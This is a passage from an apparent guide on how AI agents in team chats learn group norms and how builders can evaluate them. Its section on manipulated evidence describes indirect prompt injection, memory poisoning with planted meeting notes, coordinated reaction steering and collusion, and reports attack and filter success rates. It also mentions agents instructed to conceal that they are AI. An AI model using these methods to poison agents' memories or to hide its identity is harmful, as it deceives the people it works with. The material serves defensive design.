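
(0.9 × 140 + 0.2 × 60) ÷ 200 = 69 per cent approval

Counting members, so that each person's average has equal weight, gives:

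(0.9 × 3 + 0.2 × 9) ÷ 12 = 37.5 per cent approval

The first figure describes what the channel usually looks like, so it is better evidence of the descriptive norm. The second is closer to the injunctive norm because three people can't determine the result for all twelve. An agent deciding whether to joke in front of everyone should give the second figure more weight.

Counting members makes the result less stable, though, because the nine quieter members wrote fewer than seven replies each on average. Someone who wrote only two can score only 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Neither average describes an actual member. Three people enjoy jokes and nine mostly don't, so the agent could joke with the three in their own thread and write plainly in the channel.

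### What neither count can repair

Both counts leave out people who never replied. Suppose the group has eight more members who ignored every joke. Approval across all 20 members is 22.5 per cent if none of those eight likes jokes and 62.5 per cent if all of them do, so the log isn't enough to tell whether a majority approves.

An agent can try to draw quiet members out. Alsobay et al. (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found that every member contributed a new fact in 61 per cent of the groups that a language model facilitated, compared with 47 per cent with a human facilitator and 39 per cent with none. They call this evidence suggestive. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), where groups of three divided money among charities, a facilitating model did not make people's shares of the conversation more equal. The two results are compatible, since a quiet person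 can add one fact while others still do most of the talking. To learn a norm, an agent may need only one honest answer from each quiet member, and asking privately is an easier way to get it.

If a builder instead had a language model guess what silent members think, the guesses would probably hide the disagreement that the builder needs to find. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that human groups in which everyone spoke reached full agreement 51 per cent of the time. Groups of models that replayed the same discussions did so 85 or 96 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

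#### Deleted messages and private conversations

People often delete messages that went wrong, and those messages are some of the best evidence of a norm. Chandrasekharan and colleagues could infer Reddit's norms because they had the comments that moderators removed. An agent that reads the log later sees only the messages that remain. Its software could record that someone deleted a message without keeping the text. This would respect the member's choice and still show that something may have gone wrong.

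People also express disapproval where the agent can't see it. Some participants in the Team Agent study set up private chats without the agent, partly to keep a space of their own, and one suspected that their team used the main chat less after the agent joined. The agent joining those private chats would defeat their purpose, so its administrator can collect anonymous feedback instead.

The agent can also change the behaviour it is trying to learn from. One participant noticed that when Team Agent reacted to a request for help, colleagues assumed that someone was dealing with it and said nothing. An agent that learned from this silence might conclude that the team does not answer such requests. Messages from before the agent arrived are unaffected, but they are the first to go out of date. The software should at least mark which exchanges the agent took part in, so that the agent can give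 less weight to silence in those exchanges.

#### Customs that members privately dislike

Members can also be wrong about what the others think. In pluralistic ignorance, people privately reject a norm but go along with it because they think the others accept it. Prentice and Miller (1993), in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*, found that students believed they were less comfortable with campus drinking than the average student was, which can't have been true of them all. Over a semester, the men's own attitudes moved towards what they had wrongly thought was the norm, while the women's did not.

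The team that answers messages at eleven at night may have this problem. Each member sees the others reply and concludes that they don't mind, so each keeps replying. Counting members instead of messages would not help, because everyone follows the habit. If the agent asked one member whether the team minds late messages, that member would probably say no, having made the same mistake as everyone else. If the agent also sent late reminders, it would make the habit look even more popular.

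The remedy is an anonymous poll with two questions: "Would you like late messages to stop?" and "How many of your colleagues would?" Suppose six of eight people want them to stop, but on average they guess that only two of their colleagues do. The gap shows the misunderstanding, and sharing the result lets the team correct it. The team should then decide what to do, since some members may depend on late replies.

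### Recognising each fault

The person who looks after an agent usually notices a symptom before knowing its cause.

| Fault | What the operator is likely to see | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated custom | Several people correct the agent in the same way within a few weeks | Ask which practice is current, and mark the old one as replaced |
| Revisions mistaken for contradictions | Authors dismiss many of the agent's comments without changing anything | Have the agent check only current versions |
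| Loose ideas treated as decisions | Nobody opens the documents the agent creates | Require a member's approval before it creates one |
| Forgotten rare custom | Complaints come around yearly or quarterly events | Measure age in occasions, or write the custom down |
| Active members dominate | The same few people respond to most of the agent's messages | Count members as well as messages, and ask the others |
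| Ambiguous reactions | Posts get many thumbs-ups, but nobody acts on them | Ask what the emoji means in this group |
| Too little evidence | The agent keeps returning to the same few topics | Have it post less, and ask members directly |
| Hidden disapproval | The channel grows quieter after the agent arrives, or people delete messages after it replies | Collect anonymous feedback |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Everyone follows a habit that most oppose in an anonymous poll | Share the result and let the team decide |

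If members begin to ignore the agent's messages, its record may be out of date or it may be serving only a few of them. The operator can check by sorting the ignored messages by recipient and by the age of the precedents that led the agent to send them. If everyone ignores messages based on old precedents but responds to the others, the record is probably out of date. If three people respond to nearly everything and the others to almost nothing, whatever the age of the precedents, the agent has probably learned what those three like. The operator can do this only if the software stores the precedents with each message.

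## Manipulated evidence and harmful norms

Someone may also tamper with a group's record on purpose. Suppose Dan, who works with Marta, approves invoices from a supplier that has been overcharging the company, and he doesn't want anyone to notice. The team's agent checks invoices against contracts and mentions any difference. Dan can't change its settings, but he can try to teach it that this team never questions an invoice.

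### Four ways to learn a bad norm

Dan could hide an instruction in a file the agent will read, such as the invoice itself. This is called indirect prompt injection. He could also plant a false precedent, such as made-up notes of a meeting where the team agreed to let small differences pass, and wait for the agent to store it. This is a form of memory poisoning, which means planting false material in an agent's memory so that the agent later acts on it. Or he could recruit two friends to steer the agent with reactions, so that every message about an invoice gets three thumbs-downs.

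A harmful norm can also be genuine. If everyone on the team covers up mistakes and thinks this is right, an agent that learns to do the same has read the evidence correctly, so better evidence would not stop it from learning the norm.

Users have been steering chatbots since at least 2016. In March of that year, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and took it offline within a day because users had coordinated to make it post racist and abusive messages.

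An agent that learns norms from everyone present is exposed to all four problems, because what people write has to change how it behaves. A language model receives instructions, messages and documents as one run of text, and can't reliably tell which is which or where each came from (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*). Groups add another difficulty, because the usual chat format has room for only one user, so software puts everyone's messages into that slot and writes their names in as ordinary text (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*).

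Persistent memory prolongs the damage. A hidden instruction otherwise works only while the file is in the agent's context, but an agent with persistent memory can read the file once and save a note that outlasts it. The agent may later treat that note as its own knowledge. A false norm can also become true because the agent follows it. If the agent stops mentioning invoices, new colleagues will see that nobody mentions them, and the log will gain real examples of people leaving them out.

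### How often planted memories work

Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the same model, on 3,240 attacks hidden in material such as web pages, emails and Slack messages. The researchers first checked whether the agent had stored the false material, then whether that material changed the agent's behavior in a new session.

OpenClaw stored the false material in 34 per cent of cases on average and HERMES in 67 per cent. For false precedents, the figures were 32 and 73 per cent. Once stored, a false precedent influenced 12 per cent of later sessions with OpenClaw and 35 per cent with HERMES. Multiplying the rates for the two stages gives an overall success rate of about 4 per cent for OpenClaw and 26 per cent for HERMES. Even at OpenClaw's lower rate, someone who could make ten independent attempts would have a 31 per cent chance of succeeding at least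 once.

Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the software around it. HERMES saves more freely and loads its saved notes into every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its notes only when it decides to. The features that help an agent remember a team's customs therefore also help an attacker. HERMES was especially prone to storing claims that an attacker had repeated across several sources (85 per cent), because it treated repetition as a sign of importance when summarising a session. An agent that infers norms from repeated behaviour has the same weakness.

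*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that remember facts about a single user. The researchers used an automated search to find reusable wording for an attack, then hid the attack in documents such as news articles and legal filings. When the false memory was about the user's preferences or beliefs, GPT-5.5 saved it 99.8 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 64.2 per cent of the time. A cruder attack worked on GPT-5.5 only 4.2 per cent of the time, so the high rate applies to a determined attacker.

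The assistants' software retrieved these memories in 90 to 95 per cent of later conversations on a related subject, but in only 3 to 8 per cent of unrelated ones, so someone who tested an assistant with a few general questions would probably notice nothing. Across all the stages, the attack succeeded in 41 to 74 per cent of related conversations, depending on the model.

*MemPoison* (2026) found something similar in ten agents without defences. Poisoned memories moved 55 to 67 per cent of their responses towards what the attacker wanted, but the same agents did over 91 per cent of their ordinary tasks correctly. Good performance on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with an agent's memory.

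Other work suggests some caution about such rates. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that one earlier attack with a success rate above 95 per cent was tested mainly in idealised conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports that another attack works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, which software could prevent by discarding duplicates. None of the experiments described here planted a norm in a working team, and Dash and colleagues explicitly left out memory that several users share. A shared agent reads material from more people, so it is probably easier for an attacker to reach, but more people might also notice that something is wrong.

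#### How well filters and warnings worked

Dash and colleagues also tried four prompt-injection filters. The best caught 68 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless material. It caught 84 per cent of attacks with recognisable patterns, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5 per cent of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Retraining or adapting the filters for memory poisoning didn't improve them much. Dan's meeting notes contain no command, so they are the kind that filters usually miss.

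Pulipaka and colleagues tested instructions to the model instead. The table shows how often, in per cent, two models still saved a false memory about preferences or beliefs. In the adapted attack, the attacker had seen the defence's format and reworked the wording.

| Defence | GPT-5.5, original attack | GPT-5.5, adapted attack | Kimi K2.6, original attack | Kimi K2.6, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
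| None | 99.8 | n/a | 95.0 | n/a |
| Plain instruction not to save memories from outside material | 94.6 | 90.4 | 86.6 | 98.8 |
| Instruction refined by automated search | 1.2 | 15.2 | 6.2 | 64.6 |
| Plain instruction, with outside material marked as untrusted | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The plain instruction, which most people setting up an agent would think of first, barely helped. Adding marks around the outside material helped a lot and still worked against the adapted attack. But DeepSeek V4-Pro saved 68 per cent of the false memories even with the same marks and instruction, so a defence that works on one model may not work on another. Marking is also harder in a group chat, where the untrusted material and the evidence the agent needs may be the same messages.

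### Steering an agent with reactions

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, examined models that companies retrain on users' upvotes and downvotes. To find the upper limit of the damage, they put false examples directly into a small model's training data, as 200 of its 2,000 examples. The retrained model chose the false claim in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions, while its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. An ordinary user can't write training data, but Hillel and colleagues report that one user could also implant false claims using only prompts and votes, by upvoting the claims whenever the model produced them.

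A team's agent usually just stores reactions, as PaperPing does, which makes the damage easier to undo because someone can delete them. It also makes the agent easier to steer. A company that retrains a model on votes from many people can hope that honest users will outnumber dishonest ones. But in a team of eight, Dan and two friends are 37.5 per cent of the members, and they may supply nearly all the reactions in a quiet week.

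If an agent posts less when people ignore it, Dan's friends could also stop it from posting about invoices by never responding. Their silence would look exactly the same as if they were busy.

### Defences and what they cost

The other defences depend on provenance, the record of who said something, where and when. Each norm the agent learns should link to the messages that support it and the accounts that wrote them, and state whether the evidence came from the chat, a file or an outside website. Dash and colleagues recommend this kind of record so that software can give less weight to entries from untrusted sources or set them aside, though they did not test it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulations of a related problem, in which checking a label for each memory's owner was enough to stop one user's memories from reaching another. The main drawback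 of provenance is the risk to privacy. A harmless note that the team dislikes public corrections may become harmful if it lists the people who complained about them. The software can show members how many people support a norm and let only an administrator see the names.

When the agent learns a norm, it should also treat chat as evidence and never as instruction. If Dan writes on 3 March that the team leaves invoices to him, the agent should record that he wrote this on that date, and not save "leave invoices to Dan" as a rule. Members can still ask the agent for things, and it should stop at once when someone objects to a message. But a remark in the chat should not become a lasting rule without further checks. This will annoy someone who types "from now on, post the summary on Mondays", because the agent will have to send them to the settings or wait for others to agree.

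Requiring support from several distinct members prevents one person from setting a norm alone, but it also slows down learning. Suppose a relevant situation comes up once a fortnight, and each time a random member of the team of eight deals with it. The agent would need about 3.5 occasions on average, or seven weeks, to see three different people follow the norm, and about seven occasions, or 14 weeks, to see five. Asking members directly is much faster, so this requirement makes most sense for norms that the agent has only inferred.

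A delay before a new norm takes effect gives people time to object. But if the norm is real, a one-week delay means the agent will keep breaking it for another week. A person's request about the messages the agent sends them can take effect immediately, since it affects nobody else.

If members can see a list of the learned norms, they can correct them, as they can correct Claude Tag's notes for a channel. But most people won't check the list, and Dan can edit it too, so the software should announce every change. Corrections must also reach copies of a norm stored outside the list. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls deletion an acute open problem in shared memory, because removing an entry means finding every copy that agents have derived from it.

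The experiments above did not test a minimum number of supporters, a delay or a visible list. The argument for these three defences is based on how the attacks work, so anyone who adopts them should test them by trying to plant a norm.

### Dan's norm goes through the checks

Suppose Dan behaves as if the norm existed, without using hidden instructions. Whenever a colleague mentions an odd invoice, he replies that the team lets these go. The agent infers that the norm is not to raise invoice errors. It requires three supporters and then waits a week. The table compares what happens when Dan acts alone and when he has two accomplices.

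| Check | Dan alone | Dan and two accomplices |
|---|---|---|
| Do the supporting messages come from current members? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the agent treat the messages only as evidence? | Yes | Yes |
| Do at least three distinct members support the norm? | No, so the agent rejects it | Yes |
| Does a week pass without an objection? | Not reached | Yes, unless someone notices |
| Does a member correct the visible list? | Not reached | Only if someone reads it |
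| Does the norm leave the agent's access and powers unchanged? | Not reached | Yes, because it only makes the agent quieter |

Collusion defeats the check on distinct members, because that check counts three accounts as three independent opinions. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, three independent replies raised the probability of a norm from 5 to 63 per cent. If one person arranged all three, they should raise it to at most 14 per cent, as a single reply did.

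The software can make collusion harder by counting only people in the staff directory, so that Dan can't use guest accounts or bots. It can also ignore several supporting messages in the same thread. But counting can't distinguish three real colleagues who conspire from three who share a custom, because both groups leave the same log.

The delay and the list then help only if one of the other five members notices the new norm. If each has a 20 per cent chance of looking at the list during the week, the chance that at least one sees the norm is 67 per cent. If the agent also posts the norm once in the channel and each has a 60 per cent chance of reading the post, the chance that at least one reads it is 99 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation is valid only if people read independently, but a single post takes the team only a couple of minutes. It is also more likely to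 reach Marta, who may know that the team never agreed to the norm.

### What a learned norm may change

Dan's norm also passes the last check in the table, which lets a learned norm make the agent quieter or change its style, but not widen its access or powers. If an attacker gets past everything else, the agent may become silent or strange, but it won't send files to outsiders or spend money. Borges similarly limited Liv to small purchases that he had approved in advance. Borges and Gill report that group members tried to manipulate Liv into committing him to expensive restaurant bills, and a fixed spending limit would have contained the loss if they had succeeded.

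The rule is sometimes inconvenient. If a team comes to expect that whoever notices a bug files it, an agent without permission to file bugs can't start filing them just because it has learned the norm. An administrator has to grant permission first, which takes a few minutes but means a person makes the decision.

It also needs a clear definition of access. A norm of posting corrections in the channel gives the agent no new data or tools, but it lets more people see the corrections. A builder should therefore count a larger audience as wider access and have someone approve it.

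The bigger weakness is the assumption that a quieter agent is safer. Dan wants the agent to stay quiet, but so would anyone with something to hide. The rule therefore needs an exception for a short list of warnings that no learned norm can suppress, such as those about money, safety or a client who is about to act on wrong information. A learned norm could still make these warnings brief and private. For invoices, the agent would write to a named finance manager as well as to Dan.

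With this exception, Dan's norm fails even if he recruits the whole team, because the exception applies no matter how many people support the norm. The list of exceptions has to stay short, though, because if it covered every kind of mistake, the agent could ignore most of what it has learned about when people want to hear from it.

### When a real norm should not be followed

An agent can learn a harmful norm even when nobody is deceiving it. Suppose the team makes fun of Ben's accent almost every day, and most members respond with laughing emojis. An agent that has learned to fit in would add a joke of its own. In their paper on LoSoNA, Winiarek and colleagues warn that agents that infer norms better may also be more likely to mirror harmful behaviour that a group rewards.

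An agent has serious reasons to defer to the group. It is an outsider that sees only text, so it may mistake teasing between old friends for bullying, much as Team Agent took a joke seriously. Many norms are also arbitrary, as Leibo and colleagues argue, so an agent that holds every group to one standard of politeness replaces local customs with the preferences of the company that built it. Whoever writes the fixed limits may also be wrong. For example, an employer might forbid staff to discuss their pay, although US federal law protects most private-sector employees who do.

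One reason to give an agent fixed limits is that a group's norms can harm people. If seven colleagues enjoy jokes about Ben's accent, their approval is good evidence that the jokes are a norm, but it doesn't show that Ben is unharmed. He may add a laughing emoji himself to avoid trouble, much as the students whom Rashidi and colleagues interviewed hid their disapproval. Clients who rely on the team's figures have even less say because they aren't in the channel. Fixed limits also work when the agent can't tell whether a norm is sincere or planted, because it responds the same way to both.

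Much of the disagreement disappears if we treat joining in, staying silent and intervening as separate choices. The arguments for deference are good reasons for the agent not to lecture Ben's colleagues about jokes it may have misunderstood. But they hardly justify making such jokes itself, since the group loses almost nothing if it doesn't. The agent should therefore stay out of the mockery and reply plainly if someone asks it to contribute. If Ben asks it for help, it can tell him whom to contact.

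Concealment is different because silence is part of the harm. In Marta's team, the author announces the correction, so everyone who relied on the figure finds out. Another team might fix the figure in next quarter's report and never tell the client. An agent in that team can still write to the author first, but if the client hasn't received the correct figure after an agreed time, the agent should alert a named person responsible for the client.

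The employer and the team should choose that person and the time limit before the agent joins, and members should know about both. An agent that reported colleagues for anything it disapproved of would make people afraid to write in front of it. Some of Team Agent's users already felt watched when it commented on their tone.

A team's custom can also break the employer's rules, for example if everyone sends client data through a personal messaging app because it is quicker. The agent should not join in, and its software should prevent it from doing so. Leaving the choice to the model is risky. Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested 26 models with several users at once and found that even the strongest often failed to prioritise consistently when the users' wishes conflicted. In one scenario, a chief executive orders a halt to a project and an engineer asks the agent to continue it. The test counts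 the chief executive's instruction as correct, so it measures whether a model follows a given hierarchy, not whether the hierarchy is right.

The law should take precedence over an employer's rule when the two conflict, but an agent is a poor judge of what the law requires. In the example about pay, the agent can decline to enforce the employer's ban and leave the question to a person. Someone who knows the law can write specific limits in advance for matters that come up often, such as handling personal data.

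### Telling people that the agent is an AI

One of the fixed limits should be that the agent discloses it is an AI. A group may like an agent that seems human, as a member of one of Liv's groups did. But newcomers and clients have not agreed to the pretence, and they probably won't recognize it.

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 786 people chat in groups of three, some of which included one or two undisclosed AI agents with ordinary first names. Each group spent ten minutes on a survival exercise, a moral dilemma or a film plot. The agents spoke unprompted. Each checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50 per cent chance of posting. Half of the agents were supportive and half were contrarian.

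Afterwards, participants labelled 32 per cent of their AI teammates and 28 per cent of their human teammates as AI. The difference was too small to show that they did better than chance. People who knew more about AI did no better than others. Participants tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly, although speed was a poor clue. Yet in groups of two people and one AI, a statistical model that used features of the chats, such as word choice, picked out the AI 95 per cent of the time.

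The researchers had told the agents to write casually, make occasional mistakes and never admit to being AI. The participants were strangers, and nobody had warned them that an AI might be present. Colleagues who work with an agent for months would have a better chance of noticing. No group in the experiment knew about the AI, so the results can't show how disclosure changes the way people treat an agent. They do show that a company can't rely on people to notice an AI in a short chat without being told.

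If people can't recognise an AI in a chat, Dan could plant a norm using two AI accounts as his accomplices, and the rest of the team might take them for contractors. The software should check identities against the staff directory instead of relying on members to notice. The statistical model might also help, but Yan and colleagues tested it on the kind of agent it was trained to recognise, and an attacker could use a different kind.

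In the European Union, disclosure is also a legal duty. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. Winiarek and colleagues, writing in June 2026, say Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. On that timetable the duty is now in force, though companies should check for later amendments.

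An account called "Invoice Agent" with a bot label may well count as obviously an AI, but Liv, with a human first name, a face and its own phone number, probably would not, at least for someone who had just joined the chat. A builder can avoid the question by labelling the account and having the agent introduce itself when a newcomer or client arrives and answer truthfully when asked what it is.

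People may also need to know why the agent is speaking. Borges and Gill found that members of Liv's groups could not tell whether a message came from a request by Borges, a standing instruction or Liv's own initiative. This lets an owner disown an awkward message by blaming the agent. In Marta's team, a short line under each unprompted message would help, such as "Sent automatically because the total differs from the spreadsheet". If Dan had asked the agent to send a message, the line would name him.

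## Testing whether unsolicited messages fit

Before an agent starts posting in Marta's channel, her team has to decide what makes a message good. A public correction of her total would be accurate and polite, and its only problem would be who can read it.

A message fits a group if its content, manner, timing and audience are all acceptable to that group. Scoring the four separately helps a builder find the fault. Averaging them hides it, since the public correction fails on only one of the four and would still score 75 per cent. Even an agent that gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right only 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴).

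A test must measure both the share of the agent's messages that the group finds unacceptable and the share of needed messages that the agent fails to send. The second measure is necessary because an agent that never speaks sends no unacceptable messages.

Random sampling finds few of the times an agent should have spoken but didn't. Suppose the agent stays silent after 980 of a month's 1,000 messages, and ten of those silences are mistakes. If members review 50 silences at random each month, they will find about one mistake every two months. They will find more by reviewing occasions when the agent nearly spoke, and by working backwards from problems discovered later.

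### Five tests, from old messages to a live channel

A builder should start with tests that can't disturb anyone.

#### Replaying held-out history

For example, the agent might learn from the team's messages up to the end of June. Software then reveals July's messages one at a time and records what the agent would have posted. The agent must not see later messages, because hindsight makes timing much easier, as the PITCH results showed.

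Replaying a log takes little effort and gives every version of the agent the same test. It will quickly expose an agent that would post forty times a day. But the log has no reactions to messages that were never sent, so a replay can't show whether members would have welcomed them. It also can't show how the conversation would have continued, since a correction at ten o'clock would have changed what people said five minutes later.

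Someone therefore has to supply the right answers, and the result depends heavily on who does. *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents at 3,244 points in group conversations. About three quarters of these came from real meetings and from discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers work on shared code, and the rest were synthetic. Several language models proposed labelling each point "speak" or "stay silent", and two PhD students reviewed the unclear cases. The final set has equal numbers of each label.

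The ProACT agent looks for eight kinds of breakdown, such as a forgotten constraint or a discussion that keeps repeating itself. It speaks only if it finds one that people are not already repairing. The researchers compared it with a baseline that wrote the next reply. A separate model, GPT-5.4 Nano, judged whether each agent had acted appropriately. The table shows what percentage of the time GPT-5.4 was wrong, according to the labels and according to the judge.

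| Situation | Wrong by the labels | Wrong by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, where the label was silence | 100 | 34.8 |
| ProACT, where the label was silence | 39.3 | 10.4 |
| ProACT said nothing, where the label was to speak | About 28 | 4.7 |

The 28 per cent follows from two other figures. The judge rejected 16.5 per cent of these silences, and the rejected silences made up 4.7 per cent of all the points labelled for speaking (4.7 ÷ 0.165 ≈ 28).

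ProACT interrupted much less than the baseline by either standard, although a baseline that always replies is easy to beat. It is unclear how often ProACT still goes wrong, because the two standards differ by a factor of four to six. Neither standard came from people in the conversations. Yang and colleagues call their labels a reference rather than absolute truth, and recommend studies with people.

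The equal split also makes the agent look better than it would in an ordinary channel. If only 5 per cent of messages called for a response, an agent with ProACT's rates would speak about 409 times in 1,000 messages, 373 of them when the labels call for silence. About 91 per cent of its messages would therefore be unnecessary. The judge would accept many of them, but a team might not. A replay should therefore keep the channel's real proportion of quiet moments. It should also include long conversations, since ProACT improved the quality of GPT-5.4's messages by 0.2 points out of 5 in the first ten turns and by 1.4 points after turn 500.

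#### The same suggestion in two groups

Next, the builder gives the agent the same wrong total twice, once with the history of Marta's team and once with the history of the team next door. The agent should write to Marta privately in the first case and post in the channel in the second. The names and figures stay the same, so any difference in the agent's behavior must come from the history.

The builder should mark a pair as correct only if the agent gets both cases right. If each case were scored separately, an agent that always replies in the channel would get half of them right, which could look like partial success. When pairs are scored, an agent that always responds the same way gets zero, and one that chooses at random gets 25 per cent.

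The test histories need the same gaps as real ones. A history that included the private corrections in Marta's team would make the test too easy. A third history with no clear custom can help check that the agent doesn't invent one.

An agent that passes the test uses a group's record and draws the right conclusion from it, but the builder may still have described either group incorrectly, and members may not like the result.

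#### Drafts that only volunteers see

The agent now follows the live channel, but its drafts go only to a few volunteers from the team. The volunteers mark whether each draft's content, manner, timing and audience are acceptable, or say that the agent should stay silent. They know what is going on that day, which nobody can fully recover from a log. They should answer promptly, before they learn how things turned out.

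Some drafts can't go to volunteers. Showing three colleagues a private message about Marta's mistake, for example, would itself break the team's custom. Marta can review that draft herself, or the builder can use an invented case.

Volunteers who review the agent's drafts are probably keener on it than their colleagues are. They also read the drafts when it suits them, so the test is a poor measure of how much the messages would interrupt people. Someone who approves ten drafts one by one may still not want ten messages in a day.

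#### Withholding some messages at random

If the drafts do well, the agent can start posting one kind of message in one channel. Each time it decides to post, the software randomly either sends the message, with 80 per cent probability, or withholds and records it. Because the choice is random, the occasions when a message is sent should be similar on average to those when one is withheld, so a difference in what happens afterwards is evidence of the messages' effect.

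Suppose the agent finds 100 wrong figures and the software withholds 20 of the corrections. If colleagues notice 15 of those 20 mistakes on their own within an hour, most of the agent's corrections save the team very little. If they notice only two, the corrections are worth some annoyance.

Members should agree to this test in advance. The software should never withhold a warning when delay could do serious harm, so the test can't measure the value of the most urgent messages.

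It can also mislead if members come to depend on the agent. People who expect the agent to catch errors may stop checking totals. They will then miss more of the mistakes that the withheld messages would have pointed out, which makes the agent look more useful than it would in a team that still checked. Only a comparison with teams that have no agent would reveal this.

#### Monitoring after release

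Some effects take months to appear, because novelty wears off, customs change, and people who tolerated an agent for a week may grow tired of it. Members' continued use is useful evidence of long-term fit. Eleven PaperPing channels, for example, kept the agent for more than six months after the study.

Monitoring alone can't show whether the agent caused a change. A channel may go quiet because of the agent or because a project has ended. If a company introduces the agent to its teams in a random order over several months, it can compare the teams that have the agent with those still waiting for it.

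### Choosing the judges

Only members can say whether a message is acceptable to them, but they have limited time, and some will approve a message out of politeness. Outsiders can catch rude or confusing messages without taking up members' time, but most would see nothing wrong with correcting Marta in public.

An LLM judge can score thousands of replayed messages overnight, but it has no more information about the team than an outsider unless someone writes the norm into its prompt. LoSoNA gives its judge the norm and examples of following and breaking it. This tests whether a reply follows the stated norm, but not whether the group has that norm.

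#### The audit of LoSoNA's judge

Winiarek and colleagues checked 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found that 38 replies followed the norm, while the judge had passed only 29. The judge correctly passed 26 replies and wrongly passed 3. It correctly failed 59 and wrongly failed 12.

| | Judge passed it | Judge failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person found that it followed the norm | 26 | 12 | 38 |
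| Person found that it broke the norm | 3 | 59 | 62 |
| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes, here 26 ÷ 38, or 68 per cent. Specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails, here 59 ÷ 62, or 95 per cent. So this judge rarely passes a bad reply but fails nearly a third of the good ones. The 85 per cent agreement is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it may seem, because a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with the person on 62 of the 100 replies.

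These errors would matter more for a better agent. If 80 per cent of an agent's messages followed the norm, a judge with these rates would pass only about 56 per cent.

It is tempting to correct for this with a standard formula:

true rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the audited sample, this turns the judge's 29 per cent back into 38 per cent, as it must. But LoSoNA's judge passed 84.2 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies when the prompt mentioned a possible norm. For those, the formula gives:

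(0.842 + 0.952 − 1) ÷ (0.684 + 0.952 − 1) = 1.25

An estimate that a model follows the norm 125 per cent of the time can't be right. A judge that passes only 68 per cent of good replies could not pass 84 per cent of all replies, so its sensitivity must have been higher for this model and prompt. Perhaps it passes replies that plainly follow the norm more often than borderline ones.

The audit pooled eight models and four prompts. A random sample of 100 would include only about three replies from each combination, far too few to estimate separate error rates. Even the pooled sensitivity is uncertain, because it was estimated from 38 replies. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 53 to 81 per cent, and even at 81 per cent Gemini's corrected score is above 100.

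The person in this audit was one of the researchers, because synthetic chats have no members to ask. A builder with a real team can do better by having members label a sample of the agent's own messages. The sample should cover each kind of message, and members should label a new sample whenever the agent or the judge changes.

### Reporting disagreement

Suppose eight members rate 40 messages from each of two agents, and both agents get 75 per cent approval. Two members object to each of the first agent's messages, but the objections are spread evenly, so every member approves of 30 of the 40. The same two members object to every message from the second agent. The average approval rate doesn't show that the second agent has failed these two members completely.

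A report should therefore give each message's approval across members and each member's approval across messages. In this example, the lowest approval from any member is 75 per cent for the first agent and zero for the second. The report should also list separately the views of the person each message concerns. If Marta objects to being corrected in public and the other seven members approve, the report should not lead with 87.5 per cent approval. In a small team, these figures can easily identify people, so members should agree on who may see them.

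The endorsement share in PITCH also records disagreement among members. Wang and colleagues found that when members saw other people's choices and reconsidered their own, they kept the same ideal turn 85 per cent of the time, which suggests that most of the disagreement was real. Asking people to discuss a message until they agree could therefore hide a difference that the agent needs to respect.

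### How many judgments a team needs

Suppose the true approval rate is about 80 per cent and the team wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The usual formula gives:

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246 independent judgments

The 1.96 comes from the choice of 95 per cent confidence. An agent that posts one message per working day would need 246 working days, or nearly a year. By then the team will have changed, and the company will probably have replaced the model.

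Asking more people about each message helps less than it seems to, because a bad message tends to annoy everyone. If the correlation between two members' judgments of the same message is 0.5, four judgments provide only as much information as 1.6 independent ones. The team would still need 154 messages, which would take about seven months.

A less precise estimate, to within 10 percentage points, is often enough and takes 62 judgments, or about three months. Detecting a very low approval rate takes even less time. If the true rate were 80 per cent, members would reject five or more of the first ten messages only 3 per cent of the time, so five rejections are a good reason to stop.

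Rare harms, such as leaks of private information, are hard to measure from an agent's ordinary messages. An agent that sends 60 messages without revealing anything private could still have a true leak rate as high as 5 per cent. A team can't wait to count real leaks, so it has to test the agent with invented secrets before release.

#### What pooling hides

A company with twelve teams could collect about 250 judgments in a month by pooling 21 from each team. If nine teams approve of 95 per cent of messages and three approve of 35 per cent, the pooled approval rate would be 80 per cent, which isn't accurate for any team.

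The company can avoid this by reporting each team's count beside the total. Even with only 21 judgments per team, a difference as large as 7 approvals in one and 20 in another is unlikely to be due to chance. Pooling is safer for questions whose answers don't depend on the group, such as whether the agent's figures were correct. A pooled score is most misleading for the question of where a message should appear, because the answer depends on each group's norms.

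### Effects on the group as a whole

A group can get worse even if its members approve of every message an agent posts. Wang and colleagues recognised this risk when they designed PaperPing, and they wanted to keep its posts from crowding out productive exchanges between people, discouraging discussion or driving members to other channels. They concluded that it posted relevant papers without disrupting existing practices. But its effect on how much people posted varied between channels, so that conclusion may apply to some groups better than others.

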